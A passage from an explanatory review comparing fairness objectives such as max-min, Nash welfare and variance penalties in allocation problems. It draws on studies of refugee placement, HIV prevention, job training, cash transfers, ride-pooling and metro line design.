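The total benefit lost under max-min depends on how differently the groups respond to coaching, and here that difference is mostly an assumption. The researchers took the background rate of improvement from insurance claims and the drop-out rates from a diabetes prevention programme. Neither source showed how patients respond to the app, so the researchers assumed that a successful contact raises the chance of improvement by 25 per cent for the youngest age band, 50 per cent for the middle one and 75 per cent for the oldest.

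In another version, coaching barely helped one group, and max-min directed contacts to that group at the expense of the other five. Nash welfare kept the total as high as the total-maximising policy did, with more equal outcomes than any policy except max-min.

Max-min can reduce the total benefit more when there are more interventions to give out. In their 2023 paper on the method, Killian and colleagues simulated 100 people in five groups, two of which hardly respond to help. With 20 interventions per round, max-min made outcomes 20 times more equal than the total-maximising policy did, with almost no reduction in the total. With 33, it reduced the total much more because it concentrated on the two unresponsive groups, probably because the other three had by then risen above them. In a second simulation, of a telephone health programme for mothers, the fair policies reduced the total by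 at most 15 per cent and made outcomes two to four times more equal.

Nash welfare favours small groups. It multiplies the groups' total benefits together, so what matters is the percentage gain, and one intervention raises the total of a five-person group by a larger percentage than that of a 25-person group. Dividing each group's total by its size doesn't help, because that only multiplies the product by a constant. Killian and colleagues correct the bias by duplicating members of the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, allocating the budget, and then scaling each group's share back to its real size.

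### Places for refugees

Freund, Lykouris and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment*, replayed decisions about where in a country to settle refugees. Cases, each a person or a family, arrive one at a time, and the agency must choose a location for each before seeing the next. For each location, a machine-learning model predicts the chance that someone in the case will find work within 90 days in the United States or two years in the Netherlands. A group's benefit is the average of these chances across its cases. The records cover 1,175 American cases from 2016, in 26 groups by country of origin, and 1,543 Dutch cases, grouped either into ten age bands or into seven levels of education.

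They first apply max-min, finding the highest floor that every group could reach, and then maximise total employment among the assignments that give each group at least that floor. The second step breaks the ties that plain max-min can leave, in favour of higher employment.

A small example from the paper shows what the floor does. Two groups of 50 people share two towns with 50 places each.

| Group | Chance of work in town 1 | Chance of work in town 2 |
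|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Maximising employment sends group A to town 1 and group B to town 2, and 50 people are expected to find work. Max-min swaps the two groups, which doubles B's chance of work to 0.2 but lowers A's to 0.7 and the expected number employed to 45. A variance-penalised objective also favours the swap once λ reaches 2/3. Above λ = 2, A is far enough ahead that its marginal weight becomes negative. The planner can't act on this because the two towns have exactly enough places for everyone. If a third town had spare places and fewer jobs, the variance-penalised planner would send some of group A there.

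An agency that has to decide case by case can't solve this problem all at once. The standard method gives each location a deduction, which reflects what later cases would lose if one more place there were filled, and sends each case to the location where its chance of work minus the deduction is highest. In the example, a place in town 1 adds 0.2 to A's chance and 0.1 to B's, so if town 1's deduction is 0.15 higher than town 2's, only A goes to town 1. Freund and colleagues multiply the chances of groups that would otherwise miss their floor. If B's chances are multiplied by 2.2, a place in town 1 adds 0.22 for B, and a difference of 0.21 sends B there instead of A. The multipliers work like the adversary's group weights in the game behind max-min.

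The multipliers protect large groups, whose results average out over many cases, but some countries of origin in the American data had only one case. A second version of the method therefore reserves a few places at every location and sends a case directly to its best location when its group is falling short. The table gives expected employment as a percentage of the highest possible, averaged over 50 resamplings of the 2016 cases.

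| Groups | No fairness rule | Max-min floor, all cases known in advance | Multipliers | Multipliers and reserved places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, age | 98% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Netherlands, education | 98% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| United States, country of origin | 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

Random placement, which is close to traditional practice, reached 46 per cent of the highest possible employment in the Netherlands and 67 per cent in the United States. Using any of these rules instead of random placement therefore matters far more than which rule is used.

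The gain for the worst-off group was large. Freund and colleagues measured each group's employment as a percentage of its floor and recorded the lowest result. Without a fairness rule, the lowest group fell below half of its floor in several tests. It reached at least 91 per cent with multipliers in the Dutch data, and at least 92 per cent with multipliers and reserved places in the American data. These figures cover max-min and two milder floors. One guarantees each group what random placement would give it, and the other guarantees what the group could achieve with its proportional share of the places. When all cases were known in advance, the milder floors caused no loss visible in rounded percentages.

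Freund and colleagues attribute the small loss in total employment to correlated predictions, meaning that people tend to have better chances in the same towns. Suppose one person has chances of 0.7 and 0.4 in two towns, and someone from another group has 0.68 and 0.39. Swapping their places changes the expected number of jobs by 0.01 but moves almost 0.3 of a job from one group to the other. Group size may also matter. If the only case from some country has poor prospects everywhere, that case sets the max-min floor for all 26 groups, and a low floor can be met with little loss of employment.

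All of these results are predictions. The analysis uses the same model to choose the assignment and to score it, and assumes the model is exactly right. If the model is less accurate for some groups than for others, the real floors could differ from the predicted ones.

### A squared-deviation penalty in HIV prevention

*Efficient and equitable HIV prevention* (Verguet, 2013) is an early example of the other objective. It models a one-year, $10 million programme of male circumcision in South Africa. Circumcision lowers a man's risk of catching HIV from a female partner. The money pays for 75 circumcisers and 176,250 operations. The groups are the nine provinces.

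The objective adds an efficiency score to an equality score. The efficiency score is the number of infections averted as a fraction of the most the programme could avert. The equality score falls as the squared differences between each province's access to the operation and the national average increase. Because one score is based on infections and the other on operations per man, the objective resembles the variance-penalised objective but is not an exact case of it. The next table describes three of the paper's plans. Its last column is Verguet's number of operations divided by the number of uncircumcised men in each province.

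| Plan | Infections averted | Circumcisers in KwaZulu-Natal | Provinces with none | Lowest share of uncircumcised men reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency only | 4,008 | 75 | 8 | 0% |
| Equal weight on both | 3,749 | 42 | 2 | 0% |
| Equality only | 3,198 | 16 | 0 | 2.6% |

Verguet concludes that equality sacrifices little efficiency, because the plan with equal weights averts only 6 per cent fewer infections than the most efficient one. That is fair as a description of the average, but the plan changes nothing for the worst-off provinces. The Western Cape and Limpopo, which have two of the three lowest rates of HIV, still get no circumcisers. A squared penalty can fall a long way while some groups stay at zero, because most of the fall comes from reducing KwaZulu-Natal's very high access. Of the three plans, max-min on access would choose the equality-only one, which averts 20 per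 cent fewer infections than the most efficient plan.

The study of Oregon's health insurance by Frauen and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison on a real programme, and neither max-min nor a gap penalty made a clear difference there. Verguet did not test max-min, and the diabetes and refugee studies did not test a variance penalty.

Equal access to the operation also gives provinces unequal benefits. By Verguet's formula, using each province's overall HIV rate, an operation in KwaZulu-Natal averts about 2.6 times as many infections as one in the Western Cape. A planner who applied max-min to infections averted per man would therefore provide more operations per man in the Western Cape than in KwaZulu-Natal, although men in the Western Cape are at much lower risk.

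The model covers a single year and leaves out infections that circumcised men would otherwise have passed on. It also assumes that every man has one partner and that provinces differ only in the few characteristics it includes.

### The worst-off quarter of job applicants

Max-min between groups does not account for people who do badly inside a group that is doing well. Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, instead maximise the average outcome of the worst-off share α of the population, regardless of group. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches max-min across individuals. It is the same measure as conditional value at risk, applied to people instead of groups.

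They tested it on a randomised trial of the Job Training Partnership Act, an American programme of training and help with finding work. The data cover 9,223 applicants, of whom a random two thirds could join the programme. The outcome is each applicant's earnings 30 months after assignment. A policy offers the programme to applicants whose weighted sum of years of education and previous earnings is above a threshold. The table shows the estimated results of several policies.

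| Policy | Average earnings of the worst-off quarter | Average earnings of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to no one | $377 | $15,241 |
| Offer to everyone | $451 | $16,520 |
| Best rule for the worst-off 25% | $531 | $15,773 |
| Best rule for the worst-off 30% | $525 | $16,093 |
| Best rule for the worst-off 50% | $495 | $16,266 |
| Best rule for the average | $453 | $16,673 |

Compared with the rule that maximises average earnings, the rule that maximises the worst-off quarter's earnings raises them by 17 per cent and lowers the average by 5 per cent. Fan and colleagues see this as a reason for planners who want more equality to focus on the worst-off 25 or 30 per cent.

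In dollars, the exchange looks much less attractive. The worst-off quarter gains $78 each, while the average over all applicants falls by $900. The other three quarters therefore lose an average of about $1,230 each, or $47 for every dollar that reaches the bottom quarter. Targeting the worst-off 30 per cent gets the bottom quarter almost as much, at a cost to the others of about $33 per dollar. Someone who gives strict priority to the worst-off would still accept either rate, but most people would want to know the rate before deciding.

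The gain is also uncertain. The two bottom-quarter figures, $531 and $453, have standard errors of $47 and $41. A 95 per cent interval for the $531 that allows for several rules being equally good runs from $146 to $915. Fan and colleagues then built a synthetic population of a million people resembling the applicants, so that they knew the true values. With samples of 2,000, their estimate of the bottom quarter's earnings was off by an average of $192 from the true value of $1,119. With samples of 10,000, the error fell to $44. The bottom quarter's average is harder to estimate than the overall average because it uses only a quarter of the sample.

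The worst-off quarter can include different people under different policies, so the $78 is not a gain to a fixed set of people. It also doesn't show whether any protected group does better.

### Whether the worst-off gain most

When the planner measures final levels instead of gains, maximising the average and max-min favour the same allocation if the worst-off group also gains most from each unit of the resource, until that group catches up. Suppose group A at the clinic starts with 0 points of health and group B with 100, and a slot still gives A 3 points and B 1. With 33 slots, maximising the average, max-min and the variance penalty all lead the planner to give every slot to A, which ends on 99 points while B stays on 100. The objectives lead to different allocations only after A has caught up. With 100 slots, maximising the average leaves A on 300 and B on 100, while max-min brings both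 to 150.

Verguet's programme is a case of this kind if the planner measures the rate at which men catch HIV instead of their access to the operation. KwaZulu-Natal has the highest rate, and an operation there averts the most infections. By the same formula as before, its men would still face the highest rate after receiving all 176,250 operations. Max-min on the final rate therefore chooses the same plan as maximising the infections averted, which puts all 75 circumcisers in that province and looked the most unequal when measured by access. A variance penalty on the rate, with provinces weighted by population, also leads to this plan.

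Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, examined whether this happens elsewhere, using data from five randomised trials. The trials covered large one-off grants to very poor families in India, an American job-training scheme, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and small classes in Tennessee schools. Sharma and Wilder predicted each person's outcome without help, which they call baseline risk, and estimated how the gain from help varied with it.

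People at higher risk seemed to gain more in most of the trials, but in the job-training trial the estimated gain barely changed with risk. The confidence intervals were wide in all the trials, and there was very little statistically significant evidence that the worst-off gain more. Estimated gains also varied widely among people at the same level of risk. Need is therefore at best a weak guide to benefit in these five settings, though choosing people by need is probably better than choosing them at random.

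Sharma and Wilder then compared two ways of choosing whom to help. Risk-based targeting picks the people with the worst predicted outcomes, and effect-based targeting picks those the model expects to gain most. When the methods used only the characteristics recorded in the trials, effect-based targeting was clearly better only in the class-size trial. In three of the trials, the methods were statistically hard to tell apart. In a second test, they let the effect-based method use people's actual outcomes, which no real planner could do. It then produced a significantly higher total in all five trials. Outcomes reflect luck as well as lasting differences between people, so this test may overstate what better prediction would achieve.

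A planner who cares more about the worst-off might still prefer risk-based targeting. The researchers calculated how much more weight the planner would have to give a person at the 75th percentile of risk than one at the 25th for risk-based targeting to be the better choice. The table shows their results as ratios, using the versions in which they removed 10 per cent of the data in a way that biased the estimated gains, as happens when data come from ordinary records rather than a trial.

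| Trial | Gains predicted from recorded characteristics | Gains estimated with outcomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to poor families | Risk-based no worse, even with equal weights | 70 |
| Job training | No ratio below 100 | 26 |
| Sore throat | Risk-based no worse, even with equal weights | 55 |
| Acupuncture | 4.5 | 43 |
| Small classes | 4.5 | No ratio below 100 |

Where risk-based targeting does better with equal weights, it is mostly because the planner cannot tell who would gain most, so this doesn't show that the worst-off gain most. With better predictions, a planner would need to weight the worst-off very heavily to justify choosing by risk alone. Max-min between individuals weights them even more heavily. A planner who applies max-min to a few large groups needs only each group's average gain, which takes far less data to estimate than each person's.

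Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, found a clearer conflict in a randomised trial of cash transfers in rural Kenya. They used data on 4,749 eligible households to predict how much each would consume without the money and how much it would gain from it. They then compared the most deprived half of households with the half predicted to gain most. The most deprived half consumed 45 per cent less per person, but the transfer raised consumption by 64 per cent more in the half predicted to gain most.

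Household size was the best predictor of both how much a household gained from the cash and how deprived it was without it. Larger households gained more and were less deprived. Households headed by middle-aged adults tended to gain most, while those headed by the young or the old tended to be the most deprived. Households that had applied for a loan in the past year also gained more, which suggests that some had investments in mind and lacked the money to make them. The poorest may lack investment opportunities, which may be partly why they are poor.

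Haushofer and colleagues then asked which households a planner would choose under a welfare function that gives more weight to gains for poorer households. Over the range of inequality aversion they considered conventional, the planner never chose more of the most deprived households than of those that gained most. This is evidence against targeting by poverty alone, but not against max-min, which corresponds to infinite inequality aversion and so lies outside that range.

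The results depended on the statistical method. Ordinary regression picked households that were somewhat poorer but gained much less, because it wrongly predicted that poor households would gain a lot. An error that lowers a household's predicted consumption without the transfer also raises its predicted gain. Simple methods can therefore wrongly suggest that the worst-off gain most, which may mislead planners who hope to help them without reducing the total gain.

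One trial in one country doesn't settle the question, and Haushofer and colleagues cite work in Niger by Premand and Schnitzer that found no evidence of a conflict between targeting by need and targeting by impact. Haushofer's team also suggests that a government with several programmes could give cash to those who gain most from it and use other programmes to remove whatever holds back the poorest.

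### How measurement changes the verdict

In the job-training data, whether the worst-off gain more or less than average depends on whether gains are measured in dollars or percentages. Offering the programme to everyone instead of no one raises the earnings of the bottom quarter by $74, or 20 per cent, and average earnings by $1,279, or 8 per cent.

The same problem appears in the homelessness records of Mashiat and colleagues. The best and worst services differed by 0.07 on average for households without children and by 0.04 for families. If a planner gives both groups a gain of 0.03 over the worst service, childless households fall 0.04 short of their best service and families only 0.01 short. If the planner instead equalises the shortfall at 0.02, childless households gain 0.05 and families gain 0.02, and now families seem to lose out.

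Singh, Kanich and Kash (2026), in *Effect of Resources on the Efficiency-Fairness Tradeoff for Allocation Problems*, study how such choices change the conclusion when a budget grows or shrinks. They illustrate this with street sweepers in a city with two regions. Their example would fit, for instance, a case where one sweeper takes four days to cover region A and one day to cover region B.

A city could count the need its sweepers meet or an outcome for residents, such as the time between cleanings. If it counts need, and a sweeper in region A always meets four times as much need as one in region B, the efficient plan is to send every sweeper to A, including any added later, so the gap between the regions grows in proportion to the budget. If it counts the time between cleanings, each extra sweeper in a region helps less, since a second halves the wait but a third cuts it by only a third.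 The efficient plan is then to put two sweepers in A for every one in B, and adding sweepers narrows the gap in hours.

The next table shows the second plan as the city goes from 3 sweepers to 24. As in the paper, clean days are the days in a 30-day month minus the time between cleanings.

| Measure | 3 sweepers | 24 sweepers |
|---|---|---|
| Time between cleanings, A and B | 2 days and 1 day | 6 hours and 3 hours |
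| Difference in waiting time | 24 hours | 3 hours |
| Ratio of waiting times | 2 | 2 |
| Clean days, A and B | 28 and 29 | 29.75 and 29.875 |
| Ratio of clean days | 1.04 | 1.004 |

Judged by the ratio of waiting times, the city is no fairer with eight times as many sweepers. Singh and colleagues think this is unreasonable, and ask whether the city would still be judged no fairer if the waits were six minutes and three minutes, or six seconds and three seconds. The ratio of clean days has the opposite fault, because it makes the city look almost perfectly fair from the start. They advise particular caution when combining a relative measure of fairness with a measure of cost, such as waiting time, if the budget may change. Comparing differences instead of ratios avoids this problem, though people find differences harder to interpret.

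Max-min and the variance penalty each give the same allocation whether the planner measures waiting time or clean days, because subtracting every wait from 30 turns the longest wait into the lowest benefit and leaves the variance unchanged. Under both objectives, the allocation changes when the planner measures outcomes instead of need. With 24 sweepers, max-min on need met puts about a fifth of them in A, so that both regions have the same amount of need met. Max-min on waiting times puts 19 in A and 5 in B, so that residents of both regions wait about five hours.

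Singh and colleagues explain such patterns with a property called homogeneity. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by s multiplies its value by $s^k$. Waiting times have degree −1, because eight times as many sweepers, divided in the same shares, cut every wait to an eighth. The ratio of two such times has degree zero, so it doesn't change with the number of sweepers if the shares stay the same. Singh and colleagues also prove that if the group benefits and the planner's objective are both homogeneous, the best shares are the same at every budget.

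That result applies to max-min and the standard-deviation penalty but not to the variance-penalised objective, which is why group A's share of the clinic's slots changed with the budget even though λ stayed fixed.

Singh and colleagues tested the theory on restaurant inspection schedules, using past data from Chicago. The results were broadly in line with the theory, even though inspectors can't be divided and the benefits to each group are only approximately homogeneous. The city did not change its schedule.

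## Evidence from ride-pooling and transport planning

Researchers have tested variance penalties most directly in transport, both in ride-pooling, where a platform sends drivers to passengers who may share a vehicle with strangers, and in choosing the route of a new metro line. All the results come from simulations.

### How a platform assigns rides

A ride-pooling platform repeats the same steps about once a minute:

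1. It collects the new requests, each with a pick-up point, a destination and a time.
2. For every vehicle, it lists the sets of requests that the vehicle could add without making anyone wait too long. The list always includes adding nobody.
3. It scores each set. The score is the immediate reward, such as the fares or the number of passengers, plus an estimate of how valuable the vehicle's new position will be for later requests.
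4. An integer programme picks one set for each vehicle. It gives no request to two vehicles and makes the total score as high as possible.

Suppose vehicle 1 scores 3 for taking passenger P, 2 for taking passenger Q and 4 for taking both, while vehicle 2 can reach only P, with a score of 2.5. Vehicle 1's best option alone is to take both passengers, for a total of 4. The programme instead assigns Q to vehicle 1 and P to vehicle 2, for a total of 4.5. A platform can make the assignment fairer by changing the scores.

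### Penalising unequal service and unequal income

Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, built variance into the scores. They simulated fleets of 10 to 200 four-seat vehicles using New York taxi records from spring 2016, and tested each method on one day of requests. The records don't include passengers' race, so the researchers divided the city by location into ten neighbourhoods as a stand-in for protected groups. A neighbourhood's benefit is its success rate, the share of its requests that the platform serves.

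Their rider-side objective is total fares minus λ times the variance of the ten success rates. The driver-side objective is total fares minus λ times the variance of drivers' incomes. They compared both with maximising fares and with maximising the number of requests served, the goal of the best existing method.

The rider-side objective subtracts λ times the variance of success rates from total fares, so λ has to be very large. If the success rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, their variance is 0.0001. The experiments used λ values of 10⁸, 10⁹ and 10¹⁰, which would deduct $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million for that variance.

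With 50 drivers, the driver-side objective served the largest share of requests, both overall and in the worst-served neighbourhood. With 200 drivers, maximising the number of requests served did best on both measures. The rider-side penalty was the only objective designed to equalise neighbourhoods, but it was not the best for the worst-served neighbourhood at either fleet size. Raman and colleagues don't describe a trend as λ rises.

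The researchers suggest that the driver-side penalty helped passengers by steering drivers towards short, cheap trips, which kept incomes close together and left time for more trips. With 200 drivers, there were too few short trips for everyone. Luck may also explain part of the result with 50 drivers, since the researchers tried seven values of λ for the driver-side objective, and the requests objective has no such setting.

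With 200 drivers, the penalty narrowed the spread of drivers' incomes by lowering them across the board. Maximising requests, the only one of the four policies with no fairness term, produced the highest total income, and none of the others raised the lowest incomes above the level it reached. It would therefore also be the best policy if judged by the lowest driver's income.

The marginal-weight formula may explain this. When the objective uses total rather than average income, a driver's weight reaches zero when their income is n/(2λ) above the average, where n is the number of drivers. The paper's chart of incomes uses λ = 2/3, so with 200 drivers the threshold is $150. Average income under the requests objective was at least $2,500 in the simulation's prices, so a driver more than 6 per cent above that average would have a negative weight. Giving such a driver another fare lowers the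 fairness-adjusted score, even if no other driver can take the passenger.

Raman and colleagues also tried redistributing income after the trips, without changing the matching. Drivers keep a fraction r of their income and pay the rest into a pool, which goes to drivers who earned less than their Shapley value. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is how much a driver adds to the fleet's income, averaged over every possible smaller fleet. With r between 0.5 and 0.9, most drivers ended up with close to their Shapley value, and a driver who doubled that value still earned substantially more (80 per cent on average at r = 0.9). Total income doesn't change. The scheme corrects for bad luck, but a driver with a low Shapley value still earns little.

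### Bonuses and penalties for individual rides

The platform in Raman and colleagues' study estimates future value with a neural network that must be retrained whenever λ changes. *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh, 2023) introduces Simple Incentives (SI), a method that keeps an existing network and adjusts its scores just before the integer programme runs.

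Kumar and colleagues derive the adjustment from the gradient of the variance, assuming that the average stays roughly constant. Like a group's marginal weight, it depends on how far the group is above or below the average. The adjusted score for a single passenger is

$$\text{original score} + \beta\,(\bar z - z_g)$$

where $z_g$ is the past service rate of the passenger's group, $\bar z$ is the average across groups, and β sets the strength of the incentive. A group consists of everyone travelling between the same two areas. For drivers, the adjustment is the gap between average income and the driver's own income, multiplied by the value of the ride.

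A variant called SI(+) keeps the bonuses for groups below the average and drops the penalties for groups above it. The table shows both versions for two passengers when the average service rate is 70 per cent.

| Method | Score: passenger from a group at 40% | Score: passenger from a group at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| SI, β = 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| SI(+), β = 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| SI, β = 10 | 4.2 | −0.5 |
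| SI(+), β = 10 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

If a vehicle can take only one of two passengers from different groups, every version with an incentive sends it to the passenger from the worse-served group. The versions differ when only the passenger from the better-served group is within reach. If adding nobody scores zero, SI with β = 10 leaves that passenger waiting and the seat empty, which is levelling down. SI(+) never does this. SI(+) also avoids the problem with penalties on squared shortfalls, because it treats the average as fixed at each step.

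Kumar and colleagues also assume that one more ride changes every group's service rate by the same amount. In fact, one ride adds a full percentage point for a group with 100 requests and a hundredth of a point for a group with 10,000. Ignoring this difference roughly amounts to weighting groups by their number of requests, so a small, badly served group gets less priority than it would if every group counted equally. The assumption also has an advantage. Under Raman and colleagues' objective, a single ride changes the variance less as the day's requests add up, so a constant λ has less and less influence. SI responds to the size of the gap, which doesn't shrink in this way.

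The method is partly linked to max-min. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough β raises the service rate of the worst-served group in the next round of matching, compared with using no incentive. The proof assumes that each vehicle takes at most one request per round and that some vehicle able to serve the worst-served group would otherwise have served another group. It doesn't cover the lowest service rate over a whole day.

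Kumar and colleagues simulated 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan for 24 hours and recorded the lowest service rate, the lowest driver income, and the Gini coefficients of service rates and incomes. They added SI to four existing matching algorithms and looked for the best improvement that kept total service above 95 per cent of its original level. Both the lowest values and the Gini coefficients improved in nearly every case. The exception was driver income under an algorithm in which each vehicle chooses for itself. SI multiplies all of a driver's rewards by the same factor, so it can influence which driver gets a ride only if a central programme compares drivers.

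SI(+) offered better trade-offs than SI, and it reached about the same passenger fairness as Raman and colleagues' method with a much higher service rate. At the extreme, SI with its penalties reached greater equality but served fewer people. Where total service fell and the lowest rate rose, some better-served groups must have lost rides, but the worst-served group gained. The opposite happened to drivers' incomes in Raman and colleagues' study.

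Kumar and colleagues then combined the passenger and driver incentives in 175 ways. Fifteen combinations beat the best existing algorithm on total service and on all four fairness measures. All fifteen used weak incentives, so their results may be close to those of the original algorithm, and some of the improvement could be due to chance because the simulation covered only one day. The lowest rate is also noisy when few people travel between two areas, since the rate for a group with five requests can only be a multiple of 20 per cent.

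### A general version of the incentives

SI works only for variance and only for ride-pooling. In *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) extend the idea to other fairness measures and resources with a method called GIFF. Like DECAF, their other method, GIFF needs a model that estimates the long-run value of each action to each agent, but it doesn't train a new model for fairness.

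For each agent's action, GIFF calculates how much the chosen fairness measure would change if only that agent acted. It lowers the action's score if other agents who could use the same resource would improve fairness more. It then combines this fairness score with the action's original value, using a weight β.

Judging each agent's action separately can make it seem worse than it is. In the DECAF example, every driver starts with no trips, so one driver's first trip appears to raise the variance, although the variance would stay at zero if every driver got one. Kumar and Yeoh prove that for variance, max-min, alpha fairness and a generalised Gini measure, the sum of the separate estimates never exceeds the true improvement. For max-min, though, every estimate is zero whenever two or more drivers are tied as the worst off.

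The ride-pooling test of GIFF and SI covers 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan between 8 a.m. and noon. It measures fairness only by variance, so it doesn't compare variance with other objectives. GIFF produced a better trade-off between variance and total service than SI, for both passengers and drivers. SI(+) gives bonuses without penalties, which protects better-off drivers from levelling down but doesn't guarantee less inequality. With strong incentives, it made trips per driver more unequal than they were with no fairness adjustment.

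The ride-pooling results don't include the lowest service rate or the lowest number of trips, and variance is a poor substitute for either. The inequality given earlier for the lowest benefit allows one driver out of 1,000 to be almost 32 standard deviations below the average. Variance could also fall because busy drivers took fewer trips, while the least busy gained nothing.

Kumar and Yeoh also tested GIFF with other fairness measures on other problems. On records of 13,940 households in a homelessness system, GIFF could cut the Gini coefficient between groups by 60 per cent for 90 per cent of the 38 characteristics they used to define groups. In a simulation of four agents sharing one job, it came close to the best equal division with either alpha fairness or the generalised Gini measure. They ran no experiments with max-min.

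### Choosing the route of a metro line

The closest thing to a direct comparison in transport is a short paper about metro lines, *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Transport Network Design through Reinforcement Learning* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2023). It divides Amsterdam and Xi'an into grids of small squares and sorts the squares into five groups by house price. A reinforcement-learning agent places stations one at a time until it reaches a limit on cost or on the number of stations. A group's benefit is the share of its travel demand that the new line serves.

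They trained agents on several rewards:

| Reward | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Share of all travel demand served |
| Variance penalty | Sum of the five groups' shares, minus λ times their variance |
| Rawls | Share served for the group that was worst off before the new line |
| Gini-weighted | Weighted sum of the groups' shares, with the largest weight on the lowest |

The Rawls reward differs from max-min because it fixes the worst-off group in advance. Suppose one line would serve 12 per cent of the poorest group's demand and 2 per cent of the next poorest group's, while another would serve 10 per cent of each. If the other groups are better served than these two under both lines, the Rawls reward favours the first line and max-min favours the second.

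The variance penalty was also probably mild. According to the project's code page, *fair transport network design*, λ was 5 in Xi'an and 3 in Amsterdam. If the code measures each share as a fraction, as the published formula does, a group in Xi'an has a marginal weight of 0.9 when it is five percentage points above the average and 1.1 when it is five points below. The weight would fall to zero only for a group 50 points above the average in Xi'an or 83 points above it in Amsterdam. Levelling down is therefore unlikely here, but a line chosen with this penalty may differ little from one chosen by the sum of the shares alone.

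Michailidis and colleagues report that the efficiency reward tended to serve the most demand at the expense of equality, while the fairness rewards did better on the goals they were designed for. They score each line by total demand served and by the Gini coefficient, but chart results by group for only some of the lines. The Gini coefficient alone is not enough to determine whether the variance penalty or the Rawls reward does more for the group that benefits least.

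*Fair Transport Network Design using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Michailidis, 2023) found that the efficient line in Amsterdam served the cheapest fifth of areas least. A line trained on the Gini-weighted reward served the five groups almost equally but satisfied 20 per cent less total demand.

*Smart Transportation Without Neurons* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) drops the variance penalty used in earlier work and uses a much simpler learning method. It compares an efficiency reward, a Rawls reward for the cheapest fifth of areas, and two Gini-weighted rewards. The more egalitarian Gini-weighted reward gives each group a quarter of the weight of the group below it, so the lowest group has 75 per cent of the total weight. This makes it the nearest equivalent to max-min in these metro studies. It produced a more equal distribution than the other Gini-weighted reward, but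 served less total demand.

The Rawls line had different effects in the two cities because how far a metro line's benefits spread depends on where people live. In Xi'an, where cheap and expensive areas are fairly well mixed, the line also helped the other groups. In Amsterdam, where the cheapest areas are concentrated in the south-east, it helped almost nobody else. The travel data also differ in quality. The Xi'an figures come from the movements of 25 million mobile phones over a month, while the Amsterdam figures are estimates from a general formula based on distance and how often people visit places (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2023, *Fairness in Transport Network Design*).

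### Leaving the choice of objective open

A city may not know in advance how much efficiency it would give up for equality. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) train one agent to find a set of good transport lines for planners to choose from. For each line, they add up the groups' benefits from lowest to highest, keeping a running total. They discard a line if another line's running totals are all at least as high and at least one is higher.

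At the clinic with the ceiling on group B's benefit, (240, 20) has running totals of 20 and 260, and (120, 20) has 20 and 140. The planner would discard (120, 20), which leaves 40 slots empty. In the earlier example with three groups, (60, 60, 120) has totals of 60, 120 and 240, and (50, 80, 80) has 50, 130 and 210. Each is higher on at least one total, so the planner would see both max-min's choice and the variance penalty's. Very unequal allocations can also remain, because one with a high enough total benefit has a higher final running total than the others.

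The method did better than standard alternatives, especially when the researchers divided each city into many groups, up to ten. They scored the whole set of lines on variety, average performance and a combination of total benefit and equality. None of these scores directly measures the benefit of the worst-served group.

All these metro studies assume that travel demand stays the same after the line opens. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates commuters who adapt to new routes at different speeds. In the simulations, expanding the network could make travel both more efficient and more unequal, particularly when fast learners took advantage of a new route before others had adjusted. A line planned to serve every group equally could still benefit some groups much more at first.
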